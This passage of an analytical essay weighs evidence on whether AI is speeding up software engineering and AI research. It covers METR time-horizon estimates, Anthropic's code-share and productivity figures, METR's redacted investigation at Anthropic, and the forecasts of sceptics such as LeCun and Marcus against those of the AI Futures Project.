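| Success on two-to-four-hour tasks | 23% | 46% |
| Success on four-to-eight-hour tasks | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 50% horizon grew 2.6-fold, doubling about every five months. That is close to the 131-day doubling time METR found for models since 2023. The 80% horizon grew by less than a third, and at that rate would take about 19 months to double. Naam's claim that real work is falling further behind therefore depends heavily on his choice of an 80% success rate.

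His choice is reasonable because a company needs reliable agents if it wants to stop checking their work. But the 80% horizon is a poor measure of progress on long tasks when many failures have nothing to do with length. Suppose a quarter of all requests, long or short, are too vague for anyone to complete from the written text. An agent that completed all the others would succeed 75% of the time at any length, so it would have an unlimited 50% horizon but no 80% horizon.

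METR's results once showed a milder version of this pattern. The Decoder noted that Claude Opus 4.5 had the longest 50% horizon on record when METR first tested it, but that its 80% horizon was about the same as those of older models.

The calculation is sensitive to small changes in the data because it uses only two points per month, both far above 16 minutes. If success on the longer tasks in October had been 32% instead of 35%, the implied 80% horizon would be 28 minutes. If it had been 38%, the horizon would be under seven minutes. The agreement with Naam's 16 minutes is therefore partly luck, especially since he raised his figure to allow for ambiguous or unsolvable requests and for faults in the agents' tools.

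These adjustments make a noticeable difference on the rough October curve, although Naam says that uncertainty about them doesn't change his overall conclusions much. If 10% of the requests were impossible, agents would have completed 51% and 39% of the possible ones, and the 80% horizon would be 26 minutes. If 20% were impossible, the horizon would be 44 minutes, about a twelfth of the nine hours that the index predicts. METR's contractors were slower than its maintainers by a similar factor, so impossible requests and familiarity with the code could explain most of the gap between the horizon and the index's prediction, though the 10% and 20% figures are invented.

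OpenAI could test whether the requests were at fault by giving engineers a sample of the short tasks that agents failed, with only the information the agents had. If the engineers failed too, the requests were at fault. If the engineers succeeded, and new models kept failing the same kinds of short task, that would be much better evidence of a limit on reliability than the 16-minute figure.

### What Anthropic counts

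According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude wrote over 80% of the code that the company merged in May 2026. The Decoder reports that the share was in the low single digits before Claude Code launched in February 2025, and that Anthropic's leaders put it above 90% if they include scripts and experimental code. These percentages cover only the writing of code. An engineer may still have chosen the task, directed Claude and reviewed the result, so Claude did not necessarily do 80% of the engineering.

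Another of Anthropic's measures covers more of the job. In September 2026, the company said that Claude had "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised this work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate how much Claude had contributed. Claude's share of the work may also differ from its share of the progress, because a few good decisions can matter more than many routine experiments.

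Anthropic's engineers also merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. The company says this figure "is almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, tried to estimate what the increase implies for research output. If research needed code and other work in fixed proportions, eight times the code would mean eight times the research. The gain is smaller if researchers now use more code for each result. Kwa found that coding agents had more than doubled a researcher's output under every model he tried, though he says others at METR disagree.

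His conclusion holds only if each new line of code is as useful and concise as lines written before 2025. That is doubtful. Demirer and colleagues found that GitHub developers who used all three kinds of AI tool produced 17 times as many lines of code but only 1.3 times as many releases. Anthropic's engineers may use agents better than most, but a program can have more lines without doing more.

Staff surveys give larger numbers. In March 2026, the median estimate among 130 Anthropic employees was that Mythos Preview had raised their output four-fold. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, explains in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* that if this were literally true, Anthropic would be just as well off with no AI tools but with every technical employee working four times as fast, including in meetings and while thinking. Redwood considers that very unlikely.

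According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, by October users of Anthropic's best internal model estimated their own gain at about 12-fold on average. METR gave this very little weight because the answers came from informal polls on the workplace chat service Slack, and because one person's gain doesn't translate directly into faster progress for a company. METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample, coarse questions and framing. In METR's own trial the year before, developers believed AI was saving them time when it was slowing them down.

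OpenAI asked its research staff what they would trade to keep their coding agents for three months, and the median answer was 40% of their team's headcount. This is a more useful question because the answer involved giving something up, though the trade was hypothetical. If 60% of a team with agents is worth as much as the whole team without them, agents multiply each remaining person's output by about 1.7. That is far below the four-fold and 12-fold gains that Anthropic's staff reported.

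### METR's investigation at Anthropic

METR's report of 5 November 2026 comes closest to an outside check. METR staff worked at Anthropic for 11 weeks, held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use. Their estimate that progress had roughly doubled in speed applies only to well-specified tasks.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimated that scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable choices of analysis gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR suggested that the index may have underrated Anthropic's earlier models, or that Anthropic tunes its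 models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

Part of the speed-up appears only in models that the public can't test. The documentation for Claude Haiku 5.5 gives an estimate of about 1.7. METR's estimate is higher because it includes models that Anthropic had not released, which also makes it more up to date but harder for others to check.

METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration as of October 2026. On a simple reading, progress without AI would have been about 1.2 times the old rate instead of 2 times. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI mostly helped as an assistant and made few fully autonomous contributions. This is compatible with Claude "leading" 26% of the work, because Anthropic's measure includes work that people supervise.

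In a report that uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran* reproduces in German, METR explains why it took the acceleration seriously. Gains normally get harder to find and depend on more computing power, so a marked acceleration would probably require a large increase in something else. METR was confident that training compute had not started growing faster, which left AI's help with research as a plausible cause. thezvi writes that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, so they probably weren't just confirming what they already believed.

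The same report warns that the index may overstate the acceleration because it covers tasks that are easy to verify. But it also mentions evidence that the index has sometimes grown more slowly than the models' practical effects. The finding makes a plateau at Anthropic in 2026 unlikely, at least on well-specified tasks. It is weaker evidence about design or requirements, which the index hardly measures.

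### Did money cause the speed-up?

The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, whom Naam cites, think much of the acceleration probably came from faster growth in spending and other inputs. They don't settle how much AI contributed. METR's finding about training compute doesn't refute them, because a company can also spend more on researchers, data and experiments.

The two explanations also overlap. Suppose Anthropic doubles its research budget and spends the extra money on running Claude. An economist could credit the progress to higher spending, and METR could credit it to AI. To separate the two, you would need to know how much the same money would have achieved if Anthropic had spent it on people and experiments. Anthropic could estimate this by giving some research teams extra money for agents and other teams the same extra amount for anything except agents.

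OpenAI offers a rough comparison, since its staff also use agents heavily. According to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*, OpenAI has progressed at a rate of 16.4 points a year on its own version of the index since August 2025, compared with the 14 that Epoch AI estimates for the industry since late 2024. That is only about 17% faster. But much of the growth in OpenAI's agent use came after May 2026, so its effects may not have shown up yet.

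### Redactions and conflicts of interest

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. METR could still publish its conclusions and say that the redactions had affected them. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions. He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but said that revealing what is speeding up Anthropic's AI development would expose commercial secrets and risk "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster".

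That argument for secrecy is reasonable, but it doesn't make the conclusions easier to verify. METR's researchers admit that much of the hidden evidence has several plausible interpretations and that they disagree among themselves. Other experts might have interpreted it differently.

METR relies on donations and takes no payment from AI companies. But the companies give it access and free use of their models, as NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports, and it could not do this kind of study without their cooperation. Anthropic was also about to go public when the report came out, and investors may pay more for a company whose progress is speeding up. OpenAI has a commercial interest too, because it sells the agents whose success it reports. But it also published the 25% success rate on serving code and its researchers' complaints about low-quality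 output, which don't help it sell the agents.

Anthropic also had a reason to report a low number. In its public report in August, it said that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled its pace. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version gave a central estimate of a speedup of just under two times. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private version. A doubling is a sensitive point for Anthropic because its safety policy has a threshold for dramatic acceleration, which Cotra, who works at METR, thinks the company has already crossed. A high estimate could please investors, while a low one could delay new safety obligations, so it is hard to tell which way self-interest would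 bias Anthropic's figures.

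## What do the two sides predict, and how have their predictions fared?

Most of the well-known sceptics think language models will fall short of human intelligence in general, but they don't predict that AI will stop getting better at programming, and some treat code as an exception. The optimists expect AI to take over the work of software engineers and AI researchers within a few years, and several now say 2027. Neither side has a good record. The optimists' dates have usually been too early, and Marcus warned in 2022 that deep learning was hitting a wall, but four years of rapid progress followed.

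### What the sceptics think is missing

In *AI for the Real World*, Gamble asked LeCun whether today's models will lead to human-level intelligence, and LeCun answered "Absolutely no". A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and LeCun estimates that the optic nerves carry about two million bytes a second. That comes to roughly 10¹⁴ bytes of visual data, about as much as all the text used to train a large language model, so he concludes that text alone will never be enough. He also says that language models can't predict the consequences of their actions, which he thinks a reliable agent must do. His company, AMI Labs, is building models meant to learn to do this from the physical world, so he has a commercial interest in the answer.

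But LeCun makes an exception for coding and mathematics, because he thinks reasoning in those fields largely consists of manipulating symbols. A coding agent can also find out what many changes do by trying them on a copy of the system. His point about consequences still matters for actions an agent can't test first, such as a change to a database that thousands of customers are using.

Brown University (2026) quotes LeCun as saying in April that within five years we might, at best, be convinced we're "on a good path towards human intelligence". *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026) reports that he called Amodei "deluded" in October.

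Marcus thinks neural networks need help from classical symbolic programs, which follow explicit rules. In *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM*, he says Claude Code succeeds because it combines the two. As evidence, he cites a central part of its leaked source code, which has 486 branch points and 12 levels of nested conditions. This is weak evidence, because almost any large program contains rules of this kind. Symbolic code also can't explain why scores on SWE-bench Verified rose so much while the harness stayed the same.

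His complaint about reliability is harder to answer. In a post reproduced in traeai's *Hot take on METR's new graph*, he objects that METR's chart shows the tasks agents complete 50% of the time, "Not 100 or 99 or even 90."

Other sceptics are more concerned with how models learn. François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI benchmarks, has long argued that skill at familiar tasks is weak evidence of the ability to adapt to new ones. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, told Dwarkesh Patel in September 2025 that language models imitate people and don't learn from the results of their own actions. Two months later Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, told Patel that models generalise far worse than people. He thought scaling up current methods would not fix this, and guessed that a system able to learn like a person was five to 20 years away.

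Karpathy expects progress to be uneven. According to TBPN Digest's *Yann LeCun says LLMs are a dead end* (2025), he argues that AI improves quickly at tasks that it can attempt many times and that a program can score, including coding, but more slowly at tasks that depend on context and common sense. AI would then be much better at fixing bugs than at deciding what a customer needs. METR's evaluations show roughly this pattern.

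### The optimists' dates

Anthropic has predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027. Amodei's essay *Machines of Loving Grace* describes this as a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, including programming, that can work alone for days or weeks. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gives the company some credit for making a prediction at all, but argues that the prediction is unlikely to come true. It also criticizes Anthropic for not defining the prediction precisely or saying what to expect along the way.

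OpenAI's target of an automated AI researcher by March 2028 is a little later. The most detailed forecasts come from the AI Futures Project, a group led by Daniel Kokotajlo that published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025. It uses three milestones:

- An automated coder exists when an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.
- A superhuman AI researcher exists when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than have the world's best human researchers without AI.
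- A top-expert-dominating AI is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks, and could automate all white-collar work.

The group's forecasts have moved in both directions:

| Date | Forecast |
|---|---|
| April 2025 | Kokotajlo's median for an intelligence explosion is 2028, though 2027 is his single most likely year |
| December 2025 | The group's median for full automation of coding moves about three to five years later |
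| April 2026 | Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder moves from late 2029 to mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Kokotajlo gives a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029 |
| November 2026 | The whole group expects a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, and gives a 35–65% chance of a top-expert-dominating AI before 2028 |

An intelligence explosion is a feedback loop in which AI speeds up research on AI. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* reports that Kokotajlo's median forecast for one moved from 2027 to 2028 while the group was writing the scenario.

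AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) attributes the December delay mainly to a better model of how AI would automate research. Kokotajlo also thought events were moving more slowly than in the scenario, and The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* reports that his forecast was "around 2030" by then. Three months later, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved his date for the automated coder earlier.

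In August the group changed its method again. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, say it is unclear which time horizon would correspond to an automated coder, or whether any finite one would. They now prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up engineers, after subtracting one so that no speed-up counts as zero. For example, if AI made engineers three times as fast, the number would be two. If that number doubled every six months, it would reach 32 after two years, making engineers 33 times as fast. Small errors in the doubling time would change the predicted date a lot, and engineers' own estimates of their speed-up have often been unreliable.

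### The November revision

METR's investigation at Anthropic was the main reason for the latest change. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate from it that AI is progressing 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise. Even in Kokotajlo's version of their model, which was the most aggressive, the chance of such a speedup by November had been less than 4%.

Lifland and colleagues estimated the date of a superhuman AI researcher in several ways. A straight-line extrapolation of AI's research judgement gave July or September 2027. Anthropic's figures for how much of its research Claude leads gave late 2027, and staff estimates of their own speed-up gave mid-2028. Lifland and colleagues then ran their old model and kept only the simulated futures in which AI had sped up progress by 1.7 times by November 2026. The median date in those futures was February 2027.

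That last date deserves less weight than the others. A model that made the observed result look so unlikely may be wrong about what causes progress, and discarding the futures that don't match the result won't fix that. Lifland and colleagues looked for the model's mistake but reached no firm conclusion. When they also required a speed-up of 1.2 times in May 2026, the predicted dates moved later. The methods also aren't independent of one another, since most rely on Anthropic's recent progress or its staff's reports.

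Several people changed their minds at about the same time. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi reports that Lifland's median forecast for a superhuman AI researcher moved from about 2030 to 2027. Zvi puts the chance of one in 2027 somewhat below 50% and warns that some people are overreacting. In another post, Zvi notes that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

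Patel, who had called the lack of continual learning a huge bottleneck, also sounds more optimistic now. According to Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*, he argues that AI research resembles mathematics, where models went from struggling to add four-digit numbers to solving famous open problems in about three years. The comparison is useful but incomplete, because a computer can check many proofs quickly with little computing power, while testing an idea for training a better model may take weeks and far more computing power.

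Naam remains unconvinced. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), which Noahpinion summarises, he argues that AI can still automate only short pieces of research and that each further improvement takes more resources. He also argued in September that there was no sign of acceleration yet. METR's report challenged that claim six weeks later, at least for Anthropic. But Mother Jones points out that OpenAI's data, which are richer, show only a small increase in OpenAI's rate of progress.

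### How much of the disagreement is about definitions?

A company could have an automated coder and still need its engineers. Under the AI Futures Project's definition, AI agents qualify as an automated coder if the company would rather lose its engineers than the agents. Suppose a company produces 100 units of software with engineers and agents together, 50 with agents alone and 20 with engineers alone. Its agents meet the definition, but losing the engineers would halve its output. An automated coder could therefore arrive years before an AI that can do an engineer's whole job.

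People can also be more optimistic about one milestone and less optimistic about another. One commenter on the LessWrong page for the April forecast, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), expected an automated coder a little sooner than Lifland did, but a top-expert-dominating AI later.

In July 2026, users of the forecasting website Metaculus collectively expected a "weakly general" AI in August 2028 and the "first general AI system" in October 2032. To meet the second definition, a system must assemble a model car as well as pass tests of knowledge, programming and conversation. Slow progress in robotics could therefore delay that milestone even if AI had already replaced every software engineer.

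The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) defines AGI as an AI that is better than the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree such a system existed before 2100. Assuming it did arrive by then, the median expert expected it in 2050, and the median superforecaster, someone with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments, expected it in 2047. The expert forecasts imply only about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050, because they give an 80% chance that it arrives before 2100 and, if it does, an even chance that it arrives by 2050.

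This panel and the AI Futures Project disagree about how fast AI will improve, and their different definitions can't explain the gap. Lifland and colleagues give a 35–65% chance that a top-expert-dominating AI will arrive before 2028, even though it has to meet a higher standard than the panel's AGI. The panel answered in April and May, before METR's report, but new evidence would have to move its median by about 20 years to close the gap. The institute itself says recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

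### Scoring the old predictions

In March 2022, Marcus argued in "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall" that larger networks might already be bringing diminishing returns, and that the field needed to combine networks with symbols. The first claim has fared badly, because since GPT-4 came out a year later, the length of tasks that METR finds AI models can complete, measured by how long they take humans, has grown from minutes to many hours. OpenAI's pretraining loss did fall slowly for years, which Marcus could cite in his defense, but it then began falling much faster.

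His second claim is harder to assess. traeai's *Gary Marcus on Deep Learning* reports his complaint that critics misread him, because he said in both 2018 and 2022 that deep learning would need supplements. Coding agents do depend on compilers, tests and other ordinary software. But Marcus didn't say in the essay how much a network could achieve with those supplements, so the essay gives no reason to expect agents to stop improving.

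Amodei predicted in March 2025 that AI would write 90% of code within three to six months and essentially all of it within a year. In October 2025, about a month after the six-month deadline, he said that the 90% figure was already true within Anthropic. That may be true only if scripts and experimental code are counted, since the company still put Claude's share of merged code at over 80% in May 2026. The prediction was about code in general, and most companies use agents less than Anthropic does. Amodei was right that AI would soon write most of the code at some companies. He also said that programmers would still have to specify what they wanted and make design decisions, so he was not predicting that AI would do the whole job.

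OpenAI did better with its October 2025 target of having an "automated research intern" by September 2026. It announced that September that it had succeeded, though by its own definition and measurements. The intern works under human direction on well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Help Net Security reported that more than half of the agents' successful four-to-eight-hour tasks still needed human intervention.

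Elon Musk's forecasting record is worse. Marcus (2026), in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, quotes Musk's April 2024 guess that AI would be smarter than any one human by around the end of 2025. Musk now says AI will be able to do anything digital at a superhuman level by the end of 2027. Marcus offered to bet him a million dollars each time and got no reply.

*AI 2027* is harder to score because it was a scenario. Lifland says in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the group that wrote it aimed to make it as plausible as possible at that level of detail, knowing that specific details were less likely to come true than vague ones. When members of the group graded it early in 2026, they found that events in 2025 had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace. The blog Second Thoughts objected that this average relied heavily on benchmark scores and data centre construction. The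 group estimated that AI's speedup of work had reached only 17% of the predicted level. Revenue had reached 80% of its predicted level, and a co-author replied that it had since passed the prediction.

By November, Lifland and colleagues were saying, based on METR's findings, that the acceleration from AI was five months ahead of the scenario. It had previously been the measure furthest behind. Either AI became much more useful to researchers in 2026, or these estimates are too rough to grade a scenario by, or both. The new figure also comes from Anthropic alone.

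Cotra made a more precise forecast in January 2026, predicting that the longest 50% time horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, with a 20% chance of more than about 40. By March, she thought this was "much too conservative" and guessed over 100 hours. The first forecast looks low, since Todd's indirect estimate for the best available models was 30 to 40 hours, but that estimate doesn't support her new guess. One surprising model led her to more than quadruple her median, and a single result is weak evidence when the measurements are this noisy.

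Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, separates claims about where AI is heading from claims about how fast it will get there. The distinction fits most of these results. Agents have taken over more and more of coding, as the optimists predicted, but usually later than they expected.

### What would change their minds?

At the end of 2024, Marcus bet Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, that AI would meet fewer than eight of ten challenges by the end of 2027. One challenge is to reliably write bug-free programs of more than 10,000 lines from a plain description or by talking to a user who isn't an expert, which few human engineers could do. Another is to write a book worthy of a Pulitzer Prize. Marcus could therefore win the bet even if agents were doing all the work of ordinary software teams.

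In December 2024, Chollet suggested a more general test, writing that AGI will have arrived when nobody can create tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 show that one set of such tasks is no longer hard for AI, so the test now depends on whether he and others can find more. LeCun's view is harder to test with software. He already accepts that language models work for code, so only success at jobs that depend on common sense and planning would clearly count against his view.

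The AI Futures Project's forecast will look wrong if 2027 ends without a superhuman AI researcher. But the forecast applies only if nobody deliberately slows development by much, so a long pause for safety reasons would make it impossible to score. Zvi says he would be surprised, though not shocked, if nobody slowed down and nothing close to such a system existed by the end of 2028.

None of these tests focuses on an engineer's whole job. Three others would measure it more directly, though neither side has agreed to them. One would measure reliability. If an agent completed about 300 varied day-long tasks without a failure, we could be 95% confident that it fails less than 1% of the time on tasks like those. Marcus should predict that this won't happen soon, while anyone who expects AI to replace engineers in 2027 should predict that it will. Engineers would have to attempt the same tasks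 for comparison, since they might not succeed 99% of the time either.

Another test would put agents in charge of a live product for a year, with no engineers to help. They might manage it if Cotra is right to suspect that most large software projects are collections of tasks that each take a few weeks. In that case, she argues, agents that could reliably do 80 hours of work might be able to keep a project of any size going, with some dividing up the work and others doing the parts and keeping careful records. She doubts that this would fully work, because people on a project rely on a shared understanding that they never write down, and splitting a six-month project into clean pieces might itself take two months.

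The third would test learning on the job. A company could give agents and newly hired engineers the same unfamiliar codebase, then compare how much each group had improved after six months. The company would have to use the same model throughout, so that gains from a better model weren't mistaken for learning from experience. Sutton's argument implies that the engineers would improve far more. Amodei's suggestion that a long context may be enough implies that agents with good notes would improve about as much as the engineers.
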